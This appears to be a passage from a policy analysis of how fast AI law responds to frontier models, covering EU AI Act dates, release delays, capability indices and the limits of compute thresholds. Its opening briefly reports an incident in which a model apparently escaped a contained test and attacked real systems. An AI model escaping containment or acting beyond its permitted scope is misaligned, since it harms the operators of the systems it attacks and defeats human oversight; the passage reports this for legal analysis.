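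The Hugging Face incident is a hard case for the testing exemption. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and attacks real systems. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act needs an update. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not make future ones reportable.

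California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. For that duty, the count should start when internal use begins.

Even in the EU, some duties come before release. Pistillo points out that developers of the most capable models covered by the Act must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including during development. Stan reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. A count from public release therefore starts after developers should already have done some of the work the law requires.

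Only the company knows when internal use began. Outsiders usually learn this, if at all, from documents the company publishes with the model. Public release is therefore the better default for comparing many models, with the internal date listed beside it where the company has disclosed one.

### Release in the regulating country

A model may reach some countries late or never. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, measures how often this happens. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and gives the most likely reason for each difference, as judged from public sources.

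The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The dataset's total of 68 delays and non-releases seems to count the two markets separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases are about 41 and 26.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

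These attributions rely partly on companies' public statements, and a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to blame regulation. Meta, for example, cited unpredictable European rules when it withheld models that handle images as well as text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta still planned to release them in the UK, which had kept the EU's data protection regulation in its own law, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference. GovAI suggests that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to clarify how they apply to language models.

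Starting the count at local release makes a government look faster when a company delays the release. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and the web version reached the EU 71 days later. The EU's duties began to apply 516 days after the announcement but 445 days after the local release. If a company never releases a model locally, the count never starts.

Local release is also hard to define. European developers could build applications on Claude 3 Opus through its API from the first day, so people in the EU may have used those products before they could use the chatbot itself. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, have the same release date everywhere. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, adds that anyone can run such models without guardrails.

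GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays, though the Act's duties for AI models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also found fewer delays over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed no public release in either market. They limited some models, including Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, and in June American export controls took Anthropic's newest models off the market. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

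*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes study co-author John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider rollout delays when they design AI rules. An assessment of a rule's drawbacks should include these delays. The count should start from local release only for rules that protect users in the country, such as a duty to label a chatbot's output.

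### Which model a law responds to

A lag counted from GPT-4's release measures a government's reaction time only if the government was reacting to GPT-4. The government may have been reacting to ChatGPT, to a later incident or to no model at all.

Official documents provide evidence of different strengths:

- The legal text names the model. The American export directive of June 2026 named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so there is little doubt about what prompted it.
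- The recitals, a committee report or an official announcement names the model. This shows that lawmakers had it in mind, though perhaps only as an example.
- The draft changed soon after the release, in a way that fits the new model better than older ones. This is weaker, because lawmakers may have planned the change earlier.

If the provision already stood in a draft before the release, the model cannot have prompted it.

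On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted separate duties for providers of "foundation models". These are a good test case because they were a forerunner of today's duties for developers. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's December 2022 position had such duties, so a new model could have prompted them. The recitals call foundation models "a recent development" without naming one, but Parliament's press release on the vote gave ChatGPT as an example of a system built on them. The vote came 196 days after ChatGPT's release and 92 days after GPT-4's.

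ChatGPT is therefore the better-supported trigger, though GPT-4 may have strengthened the case for regulation. The duties applied 976 days after ChatGPT's release, compared with 872 days after GPT-4's. But ChatGPT can't explain everything the EU did about general-purpose models, because the Council had been preparing to regulate general-purpose systems before it came out.

An incident can also start the count. If the EU amends the Act because of the Hugging Face attack, the natural starting point will be OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026. By 5 December, 137 days had passed without an amendment.

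The EU's data protection regulation, which was not a response to any language model, began to apply in May 2018, just before GovAI's study period starts. Yet data protection rules account for most of the regulatory delays in the study. Measured from GPT-4's release, the regulation's lag is almost minus five years. Lawmakers had not foreseen GPT-4, but their rules on personal data were broad enough to cover it.

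Measuring the time from GPT-4's release to each law is still a useful way to compare governments, because it gives them all the same starting date. But the result shouldn't be read as a reaction time unless documents support a link between the release and the law.

### Five models against three EU dates

The same law can be late for one model and early for another. The table shows the number of days from each model's release (or announcement, for Mythos Preview) to three stages of the AI Act.

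| Model | Enactment, 13 June 2024 | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | Power to fine, 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 457 | 872 | 1,237 |
| o1-preview | −91 | 324 | 689 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −221 | 194 | 559 |
| GPT-5 | −420 | −5 | 360 |
| Mythos Preview | −663 | −248 | 117 |

The duties came 29 months after GPT-4 and eight months before Mythos Preview. The same law and legal date can therefore be used to argue that governance is falling behind (the GPT-4 row) or that the EU was ready (the Mythos row). However, the Commission's power to fine came almost four months after even Mythos Preview.

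The middle column understates the lag for the three oldest models, because models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Counting to that date, the lag is 1,602 days for GPT-4, 1,054 for o1-preview and 924 for DeepSeek-R1. Maynard, who compares developers' training-data disclosures on a personal blog, expects a missing disclosure to look more like non-compliance after the 2027 deadline.

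A negative number also doesn't mean that the law's duties apply to the model. If any of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use it in the EU, Anthropic had probably placed it on the EU market, because the Act's definition covers supply for commercial use, whether paid or free. If none could, whether the duties apply depends on the dispute about internal models.

Reasoning models easily meet the Act's basic definition of a general-purpose model, which covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches its answers. They are less certain to fall under the Act's stricter duties, because the presumption of systemic risk is based on training compute and doesn't count the inference compute that reasoning models use.

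Agents are a harder fit. An agent is a system that usually combines a general-purpose model with tools that let it act, and different companies may supply the model and the tools. The model's developer has duties that bear on what agents can do. Pistillo notes that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers that sign the Code must also describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

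A company that builds an agent on someone else's model mainly has to follow the Act's rules for AI systems. If the agent screens job applicants, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027, 604 days (about 20 months) after the Mythos announcement. The duties for the developer of a model like Mythos Preview, by contrast, began to apply eight months before the announcement.

### Counting generations by name or compute

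The claim that governance is falling behind is partly about how many model generations pass during a lag, which depends on how one counts generations. Counting by developers' version names is the easiest method and the least reliable. GPT-5.1 came out less than 100 days after GPT-5 but was no more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a common scale that the research group Epoch AI uses to score models. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 149.6. GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1 and scored 153.3.

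Model names can understate progress as well as overstate it. DeepSeek improved R1 by about two points in May 2025 without changing its name. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored five points below o1, which the company had released two months earlier under a different naming scheme. If only whole-number versions count as new generations, OpenAI released none between GPT-4 and the day the EU's duties began to apply, five days before GPT-5 came out.

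Training compute gives a count that marketing departments can't influence. If a generation is a tenfold increase, the number of generations between two models is

generations = log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the training compute of the older and the newer model. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be log₁₀(5), or 0.7 of a generation, ahead. A full generation would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

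The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to get. Epoch AI staff have pointed out that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Like the legal thresholds, this count misses improvements from inference compute. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it would count as a step backwards on this measure.

### Counting generations by measured capability

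The ECI measures capability more directly. A single benchmark, or standard test, cannot compare models over many years, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. The index solves this by combining almost 40 benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each of them. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability.

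Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has 150, and a is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 88% on the easy benchmark and 2% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score almost 100% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The easy benchmark therefore helps distinguish between weak models, and the hard one between strong models. Models that have taken both link the two benchmarks, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have few tests in common.

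The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary because Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is therefore informative only in comparison with another model's, as the website Globaia explains. Older scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

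The EU's lag looks different when the scores are combined with the legal dates. The table lists the highest-scoring model released by each date, using Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026.

| Stage | Best model so far | ECI | Points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| Enactment, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 2.6 |
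| Duties apply, August 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 21.3 |
| Power to fine, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 36.3 |

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. China's measures, Executive Order 14110 and the EU's political agreement all came during that period. By this measure, none of them was late, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still the best available model.

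The EU was also barely behind at enactment. The gain of 2.6 points is well within the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's own score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. About 19 of the 21 points of progress between GPT-4's release and the day the duties applied came after enactment. Measured in capability, the EU fell behind mostly after negotiations had ended, while companies and regulators were preparing for the finished law. This weakens the argument that slow legislatures are the main problem, though a law enacted a year earlier could also have applied a year earlier.

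Counting generations from points requires choosing how many points make a generation. If it is ten, two generations passed between GPT-4's release and August 2025. The first ended in September 2024 with o1-mini, a smaller model released together with o1-preview, and the second ended in April 2025 with o3. If it is five, four generations passed. The choice is arbitrary, but the same number can be used for every developer, unlike version names.

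### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure capability in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take those people two hours.

Pistillo cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a doubling takes d months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

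growth = 2^(t/d)

At the long-run average rate, the horizon would grow about 18-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4's release and the start of the EU's duties. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up by 40% from October 2024, so recent growth is probably faster than that average.

A time horizon is also easy to misread. It describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it, and an agent that fails half the time is not ready to work unsupervised. The tasks cover a narrower range than those in the ECI, which also includes subjects such as mathematics. To make the two measures comparable, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon, so that doubling from one minute to two counts the same as doubling from one day to two.

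### The EU's grace period in index points

The Commission could not fine developers during the first 12 months of their duties, from August 2025 to August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The grace period was therefore worth about

14 points a year × 1 year = 14 points

That is roughly the gap between o1-preview, at 135.8, and GPT-5, at 150. The time horizon that METR measures would grow by a factor of 3.3 in 12 months if it doubles every seven months, or by a factor of about 5.3 if it doubles every five.

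Lawmakers agreed on the delay in December 2023, when progress was slower. Epoch's trend for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. The year without fines covered more than twice that much progress.

The 14-point figure is fairly robust as an average. The best score rose by 15 points between the two dates, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave an earlier estimate, in December 2025, of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Individual models are harder to predict. Epoch's 90% interval for a new leading model at the end of July 2026 ran from 160.7 to 169.2.

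None of these figures measures risk. A 14-point rise in the index could reflect better answers to mathematics questions or a new ability to break into computer networks. Capabilities that matter for a particular danger can also improve much faster than the average. CEPS reports that agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, excluding Mythos.

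A high score does not guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. The harm a model can do also depends on who has access to it and what safeguards it has. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the model but did not change its capability.

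## Why the same training compute buys more capability over time

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 21 points between GPT-4's release and August 2025. Yet most leading models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Extra compute explains little of the gain in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, scores GPT-4 at 1.60 and OpenAI's o3 at 2.51. It estimates that tripling training compute adds only about 0.18 points, a fifth of the 0.91-point difference. The rest came from better training methods and data, and from models that reason for longer before answering.

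A 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore covers models of different capability over time. A model trained with that much compute today is more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, and developers can now match the 2023 model with less compute.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g every year. After t years, a model as capable as the original threshold model needs

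C(t) = 10^25 / g^t

If g is 3 and t is 3, the model needs 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would fall far below the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, although it could do everything the original threshold model could.

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using methods three years newer is as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using the original methods. Researchers call the larger figure the newer model's effective compute.

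The result is very sensitive to g.

| g | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 |

The last column uses 10^23 FLOP because the AI Act has a second, lower compute test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose only if its training compute exceeds that figure. If g is 10, a model trained two years later could match the original threshold model with less compute than even this lower threshold. The Commission allows exceptions, so a model trained with less compute still counts as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

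### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known older estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, was a factor of 3 a year. Researchers have since published several higher estimates, and Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects most of them.

| Estimate | g | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Statistical model |
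| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Statistical model |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 (median) | 2 to 200 | Lines through the most efficient models |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | Judgement based on the other estimates |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are 95% intervals, while those for MIRI and Anson Ho are 80% intervals around personal best guesses. MIRI's best guess was 20, slightly above its median.

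The statistical approach separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They first estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then found that, among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding capability constant, compute can therefore fall each year by a factor of

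g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs.

The other approach is more direct. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a capability level and identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. The 60 in the title is an average across capability levels, with subjective weights.

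Such lines often depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction to a year gives a g of 5^12, or about 244 million. This figure is implausible, but it shows how a chance pairing of models can distort the result.

Individual cases suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used the same amount of training compute and scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. The improvement implies a g of 2 to 5.

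These estimates leave enormous uncertainty after a few years because the error compounds. Over three years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 8 if g is 2 and by a factor of 125,000 if g is 50. The evidence supports a fall of several times a year, and a g of 3 is a cautious choice for the worked example. None of the estimates is precise enough to set a legal threshold by formula.

#### Gains that depend on scale

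Past efficiency gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports a gain of 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

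On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes came before GPT-4, so the developer of a threshold model in 2023 already had them. Any fall in the compute needed to match that model must come from other changes, and a rate measured over the previous decade may not apply.

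Better data is the most likely explanation. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and Anson Ho suspects that this explains most of the recent gains. The experiments on scale are limited because none used more than 10^18 FLOP. The 10^23 figure is therefore an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000, and the EU's threshold is another 100 times higher.

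### Falling prices are a different measure

Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. It compares the lowest cost of reaching the same score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

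Using 13 as g would be a mistake because the price users pay for answers also reflects the cost of chips and the company's profit margin. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a performance level is first reached, by a factor of 75 per year, and slow to a factor of 4.7 per year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

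*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these influences. It tracks only models that anyone can download and host, because competition should keep margins on them low, and divides the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the result as a factor of about 3 per year.

But even this corrected figure concerns the operations needed to produce an answer, which can fall while training compute stays the same. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer who halves the number of parameters and doubles the training data uses the same training compute, but each word of output takes half as many operations. If the smaller model performs about as well, its answers cost less to produce while its legal classification stays the same.

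### Which operations count

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Developers can also shift work to operations that the legal compute total leaves out. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, but lists exceptions.

| Operations | Counted in the EU |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
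| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a separate model that grades the main model's work | No |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |
| Experiments that only teach researchers which methods work | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

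These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the true figure, partly because developers may have to calculate the total before training ends.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used for the parameter updates counts towards the EU total. The compute used for the attempts probably counts too, since the model learns from them, although the guidelines do not mention them by name.

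Models trained with the threshold amount of compute can become more capable even when the legal total includes post-training, because reinforcement learning adds far more capability per operation than further pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning techniques could deliver the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

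The estimated saving in training compute is rough and based on a few benchmarks, but it helps explain why GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI chose to extend post-training on a smaller model, which was quicker than experimenting on a very large one. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

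In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to post-training. For Llama 3, a large Meta model from 2024, they put supervised fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute. They also propose that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. R1's reasoning training would have been right at that limit, so the stage that made the model notable could have been exempt from detailed tracking.

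Smaller amounts of additional compute can also improve a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% of the original training compute. The improvement was specific to that kind of problem, and small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

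Reinforcement learning cannot keep reducing total training compute. Once it takes up a large share of that compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would soon return to larger runs, and a year later GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run.

### Longer reasoning at inference

Training totals also leave out inference compute, which a finished model uses more of when it reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times so that a user can pick the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference compute.

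Models can use a lot of compute to answer questions. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16 FLOP, or 100 times as much. A billion such answers would take 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU's training-compute threshold, but they would add nothing to the model's training total.

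*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces test results from the organisation ARC Prize in which performance kept improving as compute grew 10,000-fold. A model trained below a compute threshold could therefore perform like one trained above it. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more compute at inference. Nobody has measured how much inference compute can replace training compute for models in general.

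This substitution has limits. Many methods stop helping at some point, however much compute a user adds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Long reasoning also costs money on every question, whereas a developer pays for training only once. That restricts who can afford the strongest performance, though less so as prices fall.

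Adding inference to the legal total would be difficult. A developer knows its training compute before release, but users decide afterwards how often they run the model and for how long. Two companies could use the same model with very different settings. Inference counts only when a developer saves the model's reasoning to train another model, because the total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data.

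### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the answers of a stronger "teacher", so it doesn't have to discover everything from raw text and needs much less training compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a developer could repeat that with a teacher trained on 10^26 FLOP, the student would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold.

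The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate private training data with it. The generation compute can decide the outcome, for example when a student with 10 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 1 trillion parameters.

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is still well below 10^25.
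- If the developer generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, generation takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the student is above the threshold.

How a developer selects its data can matter more than the size of the student model. The developer may also be unable to calculate the total compute when the teacher model belongs to another company, because the developer does not know how many parameters the teacher has.

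Small amounts of data may be enough to help. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a model with a trillion parameters, generating them took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is half a percent of the EU's threshold, so including it in a model's training compute would rarely change the model's legal status.

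Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, so it mainly helps developers catch up. A compute threshold can still cover the teacher, and regulators can study it to learn what smaller models may soon be able to do. But the students may be exempt from the stricter duties, so the threshold is less useful for requiring safeguards on every model with a dangerous capability.

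### Research compute outside the final run

The legal total also leaves out most of the work that makes efficient training possible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that less than half of three companies' spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

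| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period with models released a quarter later, because companies pay for compute months before a release. They then converted estimates of training compute into dollars:

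cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and ran their cost calculation thousands of times with different values. With mid-range values, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million, more than three times the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 on more optimistic assumptions.

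MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from a video model whose training compute is not public. Without that family of models, the share would be about 12%. The percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

If a final run costs $25 million and accounts for 9.6% of the developer's research compute budget, the whole budget is about $260 million. A competitor that learns from published papers, or from the leading company's models, can skip some of the experiments and still train a model with the same legal total. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

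A law could not easily count the compute used in experiments toward a model's total, because one experiment may improve a dozen later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds depends on compute distinguishing stronger from weaker models made at about the same time, so it can hold even as efficiency improves. Within each of the Llama families, Ho and colleagues expected capability to rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and a similar pattern appears across the wider set of models they plotted. Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build better models instead of spending less.

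Compute is also known early. Erben and colleagues think developers can be reasonably sure, one to three weeks before the main training run begins, that a model will pass a compute threshold. Regulators can check the figure by calculating it twice, once from the chips used and once from the model's parameters and data. For 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small when thresholds are ten times apart.

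The cost of compute also keeps small developers out of scope. A capability test doesn't exclude them automatically, because someone has to run it on a model before knowing whether the model is in scope.

Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It is also much weaker for individual skills than for average performance across many tasks. Two models with the same training compute could differ greatly in how well they write malicious code, so a compute figure cannot replace a test of that ability.

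How lawmakers should update a threshold depends on which models they want it to catch. If they want every model above a fixed capability, the threshold must fall by a factor of g each year. If they want only the largest models of the day, it must rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With a g of 3, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP would after three years be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP under the first approach and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP under the second. These differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a single threshold could not serve both purposes.

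Erben and colleagues favour the second purpose and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This approach makes sense for a regulator with a small staff, because it covers the models where new capabilities are most likely to appear first. However, it would leave later models that reproduce those capabilities with less compute to other rules, even if they could do as much damage.

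Regulators can use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which large training runs to examine before they finish. The threshold misses capable models that developers distilled or trained unusually efficiently, and modest models that users run for a very long time. The AI Act allows for some errors. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can contest the classification. But designation depends on someone noticing the model and gathering evidence about it, whereas developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission themselves.

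## How the EU's 10^25 threshold aged

The AI Act's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, when GPT-4 was still the most capable model available. Thirty-nine days before they reached political agreement, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to CSIS, the order's figure became a benchmark for the negotiators, though they chose one ten times lower.

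The Act gives no reason for this number. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably wanted to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The compute estimates fit that explanation. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. By the day of the political agreement, developers had announced only three other models that Epoch lists at or above 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

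CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, since the original draft regulated AI by its use. It also questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, test of a model's risk.

A general-purpose model falls under the Act's stricter duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The definition moves with the frontier, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023. In December 2026 the presumption still covers a model trained with that much compute, however far behind the frontier it has fallen.

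### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists four extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, including through adversarial tests, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting it against theft and misuse. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

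Passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that these duties apply. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Erben and colleagues identify six moments when a developer could be said to know this. Compute estimates made during infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, are very uncertain, while the figure at the end of training is exact but comes too late for prevention. They recommend the moment when the company commits its chips to the main training run.

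The developer can include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. An early rebuttal is hard to write because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest the developer could instead compare its planned design with existing models.

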